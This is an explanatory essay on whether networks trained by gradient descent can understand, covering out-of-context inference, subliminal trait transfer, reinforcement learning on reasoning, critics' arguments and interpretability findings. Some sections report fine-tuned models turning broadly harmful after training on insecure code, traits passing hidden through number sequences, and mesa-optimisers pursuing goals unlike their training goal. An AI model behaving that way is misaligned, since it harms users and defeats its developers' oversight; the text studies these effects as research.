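In other tests, models trained on inputs and outputs of a hidden function could often write its definition, such as x + 14. Models trained only on single coin tosses could tell to some extent whether a coin landed heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The probabilities they gave for the two options were enough to classify 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models correctly by the coin they were trained on. Distinguishing such coins statistically with 90 per cent confidence would take at least 122 tosses. But performance was uneven,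 and it was poor in absolute terms when the training data mixed two unnamed functions.

Fine-tuning beat in-context learning in Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found. Treutlein and colleagues put at most 200 examples in the prompt, did not let the model write out any steps, and chose tasks to show what fine-tuning could do. The two studies also used different kinds of task. Reversing a sentence takes one step from one premise, which a model can do when the premise is in its input. Locating a city requires combining many noisy measurements, and gradient descent is good at adding up small corrections from thousands of examples.

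One can see how this might work without supposing that any update contains an inference. Suppose the model already has a map of the known cities, and training only has to choose a position u for the new one. With cᵢ for the position of a known city and dᵢ for the stated distance to it, the loss is

½ Σᵢ (‖u − cᵢ‖ − dᵢ)²

If the model places City 50337 too far from Tokyo, the weight update from an example giving the correct distance moves it closer. On a flat map, one distance leaves a circle of possible positions, but three are usually enough to fix the position. Once "City 50337" produces the same internal signals as "Paris", the model can use everything it learned about Paris in pretraining. This explanation is conjectural, and a real model has no separate variable for a city's position.

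It would also account for the contrast with the reversal curse. Daphne Barrington and her film were both new to the model, and nothing in it connected them before training, whereas the distances all pointed to a place it already knew. Treutlein and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their function task, where models trained only to work out outputs from inputs could also work out inputs from outputs. They suggest that the functions were simple and that the models had learned how to invert functions during pretraining.

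This training performed inference in the statistical sense, because it found a hidden value that explained the observations. This result does not refute the process claim, since finding the best-fitting value is also an ordinary optimisation problem, and no single update needs to represent the distances as reasons for believing that the city is Paris.

### A trait passed through numbers

Training can also teach a model something that no reader could conclude from the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it now tended to choose owls. This effect,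 which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning, occurred mainly when teacher and student had started as the same model.

The theoretical explanation uses only gradients. Suppose teacher and student both start at θ₀, and one small gradient step on the trait moves the teacher by Δ_T. Let J be the matrix of slopes, with respect to the weights, of the outputs that the student will copy. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, it moves by

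Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T

The overlap between the two movements is then

Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the same direction as the teacher, or at worst at right angles to it. Since the teacher's movement lowered the loss for the trait, any positive overlap lowers it for the student too, as long as the steps are small. The training inputs matter only through the slopes in J, and they could be numbers or random noise.

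Adding a third weight to the two-weight network is enough to show this. The network now has a public output abx and a hidden output cbx, which share the weight b, and all three weights start at 1. With x = 1, someone trains the teacher to raise its hidden output from 1 to 1.21. The weights b and c both rise to 1.1, which also raises the public output to 1.1. A student with the same starting weights learns to match only the teacher's public output. Its weights a and b rise to about 1.049, which raises its hidden output to about 1.049 too, although nobody trained it to do that.

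Another student receives the same data but starts with a = −1, b = −1 and c = 1. Its public output also rises from 1 to 1.1, and it learns the same public function as the first student. But b falls to −1.049, so its hidden output moves from −1 to −1.049, away from the teacher's.

The argument covers a single step, but Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested it over a full training run in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. It also had three extra outputs not used in this task, and the student learned to match only those, on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the students classified an average of 55 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

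The gradient for copying the extra outputs was nearly perpendicular to the gradient for classifying digits, with a cosine of only 0.0075, but the overlap was positive in 78 per cent of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each update, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent, though it still learned to match the extra outputs as well as before. The small overlap therefore produced nearly all of the student's ability to classify digits.

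A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher does not always pick up the teacher's traits. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teachers to confuse pictures of trousers with pictures of sandals, then trained students to copy only the teachers' answers about handwritten digits. In a standard type of image network, almost none of the confusion passed to the student. In a small, simple network, the student showed about 41 per cent as much confusion as the teacher. Zhang and Chen explain the difference by how much of the teacher's change is visible in the outputs that the student copies. In the three-weight example, nothing would pass if the two outputs had no weight in common.

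In language models, the effect depends on the details of fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love an animal acts roughly like a fixed vector added to the model's internal signals, and that the student learns a similar vector. Students even learned random vectors, which changed their behaviour in no recognisable way. The trait did not transfer under plain SGD, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates, but with the same data and starting model it did transfer under Adam, which gives each weight its own step size.

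Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found no effect when they fine-tuned all the weights. With LoRA, which trains a small addition to each weight matrix, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size. The effect also depended on the standard instruction at the start of each conversation. In one case the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when this instruction was the same as in training and in 12.9 per cent when there was none, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. The title is too broad if it is taken to cover every kind of network, since Kitkana and Arora trained all the weights of their digit classifiers and saw a strong effect.

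Two later results bear on whether the meaning of the data matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding noise to the teacher's weights makes its data transfer a trait more strongly, which suggests that accidental structure in the weights carries the signal. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a finding by Aden-Ali and colleagues that ordinary text, unlike numbers, can carry a trait between models with different architectures. A shared starting point cannot explain that transfer, but ordinary text may contain hints that many different models can pick up.

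### When the framing changes the lesson

In other experiments, the meaning of the training data greatly affects how the model behaves. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises a study in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws. The models also began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, did not.

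The model can be described as inferring something about itself from its training data. Someone who slips flaws into a program without a warning is probably careless or malicious, while someone who does so for a lesson is not. The change can also be described in terms of gradients. Pretraining may have given the model internal signals that make many kinds of harmful text more likely, and strengthening them would be an efficient way to make insecure code more likely. The educational examples would need no such change, because the text already contains a harmless explanation for the flaws.

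*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a way to use this dependence on framing. Developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour during training and leave it out afterwards. One test trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When later given ordinary instructions or none, these models did not show the broad misbehaviour.

The update rule for the toy language model suggests a reason. The push towards the correct next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives an insecure line of code a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 0.9, the push is 0.1, so training changes the weights much less.

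The trait does not disappear completely. The instruction "You are evil" easily brought it back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree, though it hardly resembles the training instruction. The models had learned to misbehave in certain contexts, and the content of an instruction seems to help determine which. Part of the effect may not depend on content, however, since the wolf experiment shows that training can tie a behaviour to whatever instruction was present, even one that never mentions the behaviour.

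In both the number experiment and the code experiment, gradient descent updates the weights using the slope of the loss, without interpreting the text. But the loss depends on the network's probabilities, and the network already responds to instructions according to their content, so this response affects the direction and size of the update. Predicting what a model will learn from a document may therefore require knowing how it already treats similar documents, and a description in terms of meaning can be more useful for that purpose.

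### Reasoning inside the training loop

In reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the network generates the text it is trained on, and each update makes attempts that score above average more likely. The score depends only on the answer, and the update formula has no term for whether one step supports the next, so a sound derivation and a lucky guess that reach the same answer get equal weight.

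The process claim is only about the weight updates, and reinforcement learning doesn't refute it. A broader claim, that no reasoning happens anywhere in training, is harder to defend. If the model reasons when it writes a chain of thought for a user, it also reasons when it writes one during training. Training then includes reasoning, and the updates select from its results.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) examined whether such selection can give a model new abilities, and concluded that the methods then in use did not. The base models could already produce the chains of thought that the trained models wrote, and the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six popular algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, could add new patterns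 of reasoning.

A model can score higher while its range narrows. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10 per cent of attempts, and training raises the first to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 10 to 45 per cent. With 64 attempts, however, the base model solves either problem with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 0.999

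while the trained model can never solve the second.

The update formula also makes it hard to learn from very difficult problems. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and all of them fail, every score equals the average and the update is zero. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will have at least one success in only about 0.8 per cent of such groups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum. Practising on easier problems first might raise the success rate on a hard one from 0.1 to 10 per cent. About 57 per cent of groups would then contain a success for the update to reinforce.

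Whether that would be a new ability depends partly on how unlikely a solution must be before it counts as beyond the base model's ability. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so in a trivial sense the base model can already produce every proof. In the example, it would almost certainly solve the hard problem at least once in 5,000 attempts. For a proof with a probability of one in 10³⁰, no realistic number of attempts would be enough, so a training method that made the proof likely would in practice give the model a new ability.

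## The argument from the training method to a lack of understanding

Even if no weight update involves any reasoning, the finished network might still understand something. The product claim denies this and gives the training method as the reason. It often appears together with a more modest argument, which is easier to defend:

1. Gradient descent can bring a network to a low loss whether or not the network understands its task.
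2. Gradient descent brought this network to a low loss.
3. Therefore, the low loss does not show that the network understands its task.

The networks that fitted random labels establish the first premise, because those labels contained nothing to understand. Good test scores can also be misleading evidence of understanding. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which a program reads an argument and picks the statement consistent with it. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because stealing a car at 17 should not cost someone full citizenship for life, and the program has to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". The language model BERT did almost as well as people. Researchers then noticed that words like "not" helped to predict the right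 answer. When they altered the test to remove such clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

The strong argument goes further:

1. Gradient descent on a loss made this network.
2. Gradient descent on a loss cannot make anything that understands.
3. Therefore, the network does not understand.

Without the second premise, the conclusion doesn't follow. A lens can magnify even though the grinding that made it doesn't magnify anything. Critics usually defend a more specific version of the premise, which needs two claims to be true: that training can produce only a certain kind of thing, such as a fitted curve or a store of associations, and that nothing of that kind understands.

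### Fitted curves and interpolation

In *The future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, the computer scientist François Chollet describes deep learning models as "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets". He argues that such a curve can only interpolate, or fill in the gaps between its training examples. On this view, a language model is a kind of database of small programs, and a prompt retrieves one or a blend of several. Chollet contrasts this with how people can work out a theory of rocket flight and land on the moon within a few attempts, when a network would need a dense sample of trial launches.

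Freeborn recounts an example from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who used only even numbers to train a small network to return whatever number it received. It worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones, even though 7, for example, lies between 6 and 8. If the numbers are in binary, every even number ends in 0 and every odd number in 1. The slope for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so the weights that receive the last digit never change when that digit is always 0. The failure comes from a gap in the data, which training on some odd numbers as well would fill.

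Whether networks only interpolate also depends on what counts as being between examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use the convex hull, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data points. A prediction is interpolation if the new input lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside. For points spread evenly through a ball with a large number of dimensions d, a new point almost certainly falls outside unless the number of examples exceeds about

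2^(d/2) / d

which is about 11 trillion for d = 100.

They found the same pattern in real images. A network trained on ImageNet turned each picture into 512 numbers, and the researchers kept a random selection of these. With ten numbers per picture, between 90 and 95 per cent of test images lay inside the hull of the training images, depending on the data set. With 30 numbers, at most 14 per cent did. Networks still classify images outside the hull well, so being outside it is a poor guide to whether a prediction will succeed.

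*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) replies that images have many pixels but often vary in far fewer ways, so they lie on a lower-dimensional manifold. The two sides can both be right because they define interpolation differently. If all the examples lie on a circle, a new point on the arc between two of them is outside their convex hull but between its neighbours along the circle. Chollet means interpolation in this second sense. His earlier Keras Blog essay, *The limitations of deep learning*, compares a network to a person uncrumpling a ball of paper so that points on the sheet become easy to compare. Freeborn thinks most predictions are extrapolation by the hull definition but close to interpolation on the manifold.

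A system built from such a curve may still be able to solve unfamiliar problems. Chollet argues that smooth transformations are badly suited to step-by-step logic like carrying in addition. But each step of column addition combines two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 cases to learn. If a network has learned them and can find the right digits at each step, it can add numbers much longer than any in its training data by writing down each digit and carry and then reading them back. This works because every step of a new sum is one of the cases it has learned.

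Chollet also cites errors in adding four-digit numbers as evidence that curve fitting has inherent limits. Current language models add such numbers reliably, and they are still curves fitted by gradient descent. Chollet attributes some earlier improvements to patches by thousands of people who review failures and write better answers. That could explain why a model stops failing a well-known riddle, but it is a poor explanation of how models add arbitrary numbers correctly.

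### Associations and causes

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on probability and causation, said that deep learning had produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence", according to Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines*. He based this view on a "ladder of causation" with three rungs. The lowest covers what one can learn by observing, the middle covers the effects of actions, and the highest covers what would have happened if things had gone differently. An article in The Wall Street Journal illustrates the top rung with a self-driving car that evaluates whether an accident would have happened if it had not honked at a drunken pedestrian.

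Observation alone can't always show what causes what. Suppose two machines each have two lights, A and B. In both machines, each light is on half the time and the two match 80 per cent of the time, but A influences B in the first machine and B influences A in the second. Because the statistics are the same, no amount of passive observation can tell the machines apart without further assumptions. Forcing A on can distinguish them, since B is then on with a probability of 0.8 in the first machine and 0.5 in the second.

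Pearl later withdrew the general conclusion for systems trained on text. In Mackenzie's (2023) interview *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". For example, a manual that says "light A controls light B" supplies causal information that the statistics lack. Pearl had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two soldiers on a captain's signal would have lived if one soldier had held fire. After some prompting, it correctly answered that the other soldier's shot would still have been fatal.

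Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He said it had no structure in which to place new knowledge and would need prompting from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure. That is a testable claim about one system, whereas the original argument was supposed to cover any system trained on observations. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues compared people with four language models on problems in which several causes share an effect. The models' inferences varied widely in quality, and those of GPT-3.5 were often nonsensical. All four models were trained by gradient descent, so the use of gradient descent cannot explain the differences between them.

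### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning is a relation

M ⊆ E × I

which pairs each expression e in E with the communicative intents i in I that people can use it to convey. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open, and Bender and Koller argue that form alone gives too little information to recover them.

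In Bender and Koller's best-known example, two people on separate islands exchange messages by cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict the replies and eventually takes one person's place. It can handle small talk, and when the other person describes a catapult for coconuts, "Cool idea, great job!" passes as a reply. But it can't give a useful answer when she is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it a similar question.

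Bender and Koller add the simpler example of a model trained only on Java code, with no inputs or outputs, which has no way to learn what running a program does. Children do not learn language from form alone either. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it.

There is a real gap in what text alone can teach. A reader with no body could learn from books that left is the opposite of right and still not know which side is which. But the gap comes from the data, and gradient descent could use data that fill it. Bender and Koller accept that photographs paired with text, or records of interaction, could teach a system some aspects of meaning. They also say their argument does not apply to systems trained on reading-comprehension tests, because those tests specify relations of meaning between texts. Reinforcement learning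 that scores programs by running them supplies the information about execution that was missing from the Java example. Their premise therefore applies most directly to pretraining on text alone.

Bender and Koller say that more text would not help the octopus, because people keep expressing new intents and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a system which hasn't learned meaning can only memorise, which is open to question. The 200 cases of column addition cover infinitely many sums, and regularities in text might similarly cover many new messages. Bender and Koller also say that if models trained on separate texts in two languages translated as well as models trained on matched sentences, they would conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. This is consistent with their definition, but it means that success at translation could never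 count against their premise.

### The next-token objective

A shorter argument is that a language model just predicts the next token. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls this "an engineering fact". Shanahan also says that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen, so the fact alone does not support the strong argument.

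When a network is trained to complete "347 + 285 =", its loss is low if it gives a high probability to 632. One network could store the answers for all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers while another worked each one out, and if they gave the same probabilities, their losses would be identical. The objective specifies the right output but not how to reach it, so neither the objective nor a low loss can show whether the network understands addition.

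### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a system lacks some cognitive capacity because one can describe its operations in simpler terms, such as statistics or linear algebra. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it consists of hammers hitting strings, and a brain could not think because it consists of neurons firing. The inference works only if there is also evidence that a system that works this way cannot have the capacity.

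Saying that a model is "only matrix multiplication" commits the fallacy if nothing else supports the conclusion. Chollet, Pearl, and Bender and Koller make stronger arguments, because each gives a reason why a certain kind of training should prevent a certain ability. Each of those reasons needs a separate answer.

Millière and Buckner take the modest argument seriously. They discuss Blockhead, an imaginary program that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It converses like an adult by looking up replies that people prepared in advance. Most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent, however good its answers were. Millière and Buckner suggest treating "this model is a Blockhead" as a null hypothesis to test against evidence, and argue that language models are more than Blockheads.

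A complete Blockhead could not fit inside a real model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10^102 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has fewer than 10^13 parameters. Most of those prompts are gibberish, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to list. A more realistic worry is that a model retrieves some answers and blends others from fragments. Millière and Buckner say that general facts about a model's architecture and training often cannot settle whether this happens, so researchers also need evidence from inside trained networks.

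### What later training changes

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that language models begin as next-token predictors, but argue that their function can change. Play-Doh, for example, was originally a wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds, which made it a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its manufacturer seems to have left the main product largely unchanged, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer. They think language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

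This is a good reply to the word "just", but it does little to show that models understand. If someone built a Blockhead to answer medical questions, that would be its function too. Grzankowski and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether models grasp what words mean. Their argument about function also doesn't cover a model that has only been pretrained.

Grzankowski and colleagues' second argument is that describing a model as a token predictor does not explain its particular abilities. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so that description cannot explain why only the first can name the pitchers of famous games. They compare the description to the "gene's-eye view" in biology, which treats genes as the only units of natural selection. Genes have their effects through whole genomes and organisms, so an account of the genes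 alone leaves out much of what selection acts on. Likewise, an explanation of a model's answers has to include what the model has learned about how words, sentences and topics fit together.

### The comparison with evolution

Scott Alexander uses evolution to attack the strong argument more directly in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that the argument confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped human genes by selecting for survival and reproduction, and those genes build a brain that, according to the theory of predictive coding, learns largely by predicting its next sensations. That learning produces knowledge about tigers and arithmetic. A person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, or even about predicting sensations, although both shaped the brain doing the sum. Alexander says next-token prediction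 likewise shaped a language model without determining what its internal processing looks like.

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had made a similar distinction more generally. The learning algorithm is a "base optimiser" that searches through possible parameters, while the trained network runs whatever algorithm the search found. In the two-weight network, gradient descent searches and the finished network only multiplies. A larger network could also run its own search, for example to plan a route, and Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a "mesa-optimiser". Whether a network is one depends on its internal structure rather than its outputs. Their main concern was safety, since a mesa-optimiser might pursue a different goal from the one used in training, but the distinction also undermines the strong argument,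 because a trained network need not share the properties of the search that produced it.

If natural selection counts as optimisation, human minds show that optimisation can produce understanding. This refutes the broadest version of the missing premise, but a sceptic can still say that gradient descent differs from evolution in some relevant way. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a formal link between the two. Suppose half a population behaves in one way and averages one offspring, while the other half behaves in another way and averages three. In the next generation the shares are 25 and 75 per cent. A simple reinforcement learner can change the probabilities of two responses by the same arithmetic, which also matches Bayes' rule. Pretraining, however, changes a single set of weights using the correct next token, with no population of competing variants.

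The comparison is also weaker in other places:

- Alexander calls it "slightly off", because evolution corresponds to the AI companies that choose the training method, and next-token prediction to the brain's own learning. The closer comparison therefore relies on predictive coding, which Alexander describes as a very close but not exact analogue.
- An animal that misjudges a tiger may die, whereas pretraining penalises a model only for giving low probabilities to the right tokens. Pearl thinks people are born with a causal template that they update throughout life. Nothing guarantees that training on text produces an equivalent.
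- Evolution had no library written by beings who already understood the world. A language model does, so it can lower its loss by copying the results of their understanding.
- Evolution also produced much simpler minds. Chollet compares trained networks to early brains and those of insects, which carry out fixed programs and, in Chollet's view, cannot adapt to real novelty.

These differences are reasons to doubt that a particular network understands, but none shows that gradient descent could never produce understanding. Some are also matters of degree, since reinforcement learning can reward a model for producing code that works, and in-context learning lets a model use new information. Chollet replies that in-context learning mostly retrieves functions the model has memorised. Whether he is right depends on what the trained network does with its input.

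### What understanding requires

Researchers disagree about understanding partly because they mean different things by it. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of 480 people working on language processing. Fifty-one per cent said that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49 per cent said it never could.

Mitchell and Krakauer connect human understanding with concepts, which are mental models of categories, situations and oneself that include knowledge of causes. Concepts let people generalise from a few examples, draw analogies and explain what they know. A language model may use the word "tickle" correctly without having felt a tickle. Mitchell and Krakauer thought the models of the time mostly lacked such abilities, but left open whether later ones might form concepts. They also suggested that statistical correlations on a huge scale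 might amount to a new, nonhuman kind of understanding.

Freeborn proposes a deliberately thin account of understanding that could apply to people, machines or organisations. On this account, a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks the property without just memorising it. Stable links must connect the model to its target, and the system must be able to use the model to make reasonably accurate predictions.

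| Account | What understanding requires | What to look for in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Recovering what a speaker intends from the words | Training that connects words to things outside language |
| Mitchell and Krakauer | Concepts that include causal knowledge | Analogy, explanation and generalisation from few examples |
| Freeborn | A linked internal model that tracks real regularities | Predictions that survive irrelevant changes |

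None of these accounts rules out a system just because it was trained by gradient descent. They require particular kinds of data, internal structure or ability, which training might or might not provide.

Freeborn measures the difference between a model and a memorised list by compression. If H is a hypothesis and D the data, H captures something only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L is the length of the shortest description in bits. A table of all 810,000 three-digit sums takes nearly nine million bits at 11 bits per answer, while a short program that adds takes perhaps a few thousand. Compression is not enough on its own, because BERT's trick with the word "not" also compressed the data. A second test is therefore whether predictions stay correct when irrelevant details change. BERT failed a test of this kind when researchers removed the misleading clues.

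Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. Freeborn trained two systems on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned the planet's position in the sky directly as a function of the date. It captured real patterns, including the periods when Mars appears to move backwards, but had no representation of an orbit. The other modelled the same positions using an elliptical orbit around the Sun, which training adjusted to fit the data. The fitted orbit had an eccentricity, or departure from a circle, of about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093, and a period of 687.05 days. The second system understands more about the orbit, though partly because Freeborn built in Kepler's idea of an ellipse. Both systems learned by fitting parameters to data, so the difference in understanding came from what those parameters represented.

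### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn thinks networks often do understand, but in fragments. Under this "fractured understanding hypothesis", a typical network combines many patterns that each work in some circumstances, rather than a few principles that work everywhere. It can therefore solve a hard problem and fail on an easier one that its learned patterns don't cover. Its internal variables may not match the natural variables of the subject, and a small change in the input can switch the network from a pattern that works to one that doesn't.

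The training method helps explain why a network's solution can be fragmented. A flexible network has many ways to fit its data, including patchworks of local rules, and gradient descent may reach one of these before it finds a general rule. Further training then changes little, because the updates become very small once the network is nearly certain of the correct answers, whether it found them by a general rule or a shortcut. Freeborn says a more unified solution usually requires some extra pressure towards simplicity, such as a penalty on large weights, or an architecture that limits the alternatives. Fragmentation is therefore likely but not inevitable.

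People often understand things in fragments too. Someone can catch a ball without knowing the equations of motion, and Freeborn counts that as real understanding. Critics can reasonably object that Freeborn's account requires too little, because a system can satisfy it without knowing what would happen if someone intervened. Freeborn leaves that kind of causal understanding for later work. Someone who accepts Boghossian's view of inference would also require a thinker who can be responsible for the conclusions.

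Freeborn's detailed examples cover only narrow subjects such as orbits and board games. Applying the account to a language model would raise two separate questions. The first is whether the model tracks the structure of language, such as how the parts of a sentence fit together. The second is whether anything inside it also tracks the places, objects and events that the language describes, and whether the model uses that information to make its predictions.

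## What trained networks have been found to compute

A network can reach a low loss either by storing its answers or by working them out, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the internals of trained networks to try to find out what they compute.

### How researchers read a network

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at each layer. Attention heads add information copied from earlier tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) add the results of processing each token's information separately.

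A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w · h + b, where h is the list of activations. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples so that a positive result means yes and a negative one means no. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain the fact, but the network may never use it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) illustrate this with a climate model whose state could be used to work out the position of the jet streams, even if no variable in the model stands for them.

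Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing its activations and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment by Templeton and colleagues on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One direction in the model's activations responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held that direction at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge.

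A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. To find one, researchers often run the network on two inputs and copy one component's activations from the second run into the first. If the first run's output shifts towards the second's, the component matters for the task.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used such methods to work out almost everything a small one-layer transformer does. The transformer learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The numbers ran from 0 to 112, and any larger sum had 113 subtracted from it, so 55 + 71 gave 13 instead of 126. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55.

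The trained network places each number a on a circle, at the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Its middle layers then combine the two points using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

This amounts to rotating by a and then by b. The last step gives every candidate answer c the score

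cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

which is highest, at 1, when c is correct. The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn brings the point back to where it was.

One circle hardly separates neighbouring answers. With k = 1, the correct answer 13 scores 1 and the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998. The network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 in total and 14 scores about −2.

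Several checks support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with this sum, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Keeping only ten directions in the MLP's output, one sine and one cosine for each circle, halved the loss. Removing those ten directions and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

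### The delay before generalising

The network answered all its training examples correctly early on, but did badly on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the data. Its accuracy on new examples then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues examined the network throughout training by removing either the five frequencies or everything else from its output. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. The circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorised answers faded.

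The training objective included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This penalty favours the circuit, which can answer every question with smaller weights than a memorised list needs. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, the delay disappeared. In this case, the error on the training examples did not distinguish the two methods, so an explanation of the final network has to include the penalty.

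Other networks solve the same problem differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found a second algorithm, which they called "pizza", and networks that ran several algorithms in parallel.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the activity of a one-layer transformer trained on modular multiplication reduces to a few frequencies when it is analysed in terms of exponents. If the modulus is prime, every non-zero number is a power of one suitable base, so numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. With a modulus of 7 and a base of 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier analyses had found a dense mixture of frequencies. The paper attributes this to the choice of mathematical tool, which can make an orderly network look disorganised.

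### A board inside a game model

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A written record lists only the squares played, so a reader has to work out the colour of each disc. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) presents Othello-GPT, a language model trained only to continue such records, without the rules or a picture of the board. According to Beckmann and Queloz, its moves were almost always legal, even after an opening that begins a quarter of possible games and that the researchers had kept out of the training data.

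Linear probes could not read the discs' colours well, but nonlinear probes could, with error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. The researchers then changed the activations so that they represented a disc as the opposite colour. The model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The model codes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, linear probes recovered the whole board almost perfectly, and adding a single vector to the model's activations was enough to change how it represented a disc. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5,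 on the game. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

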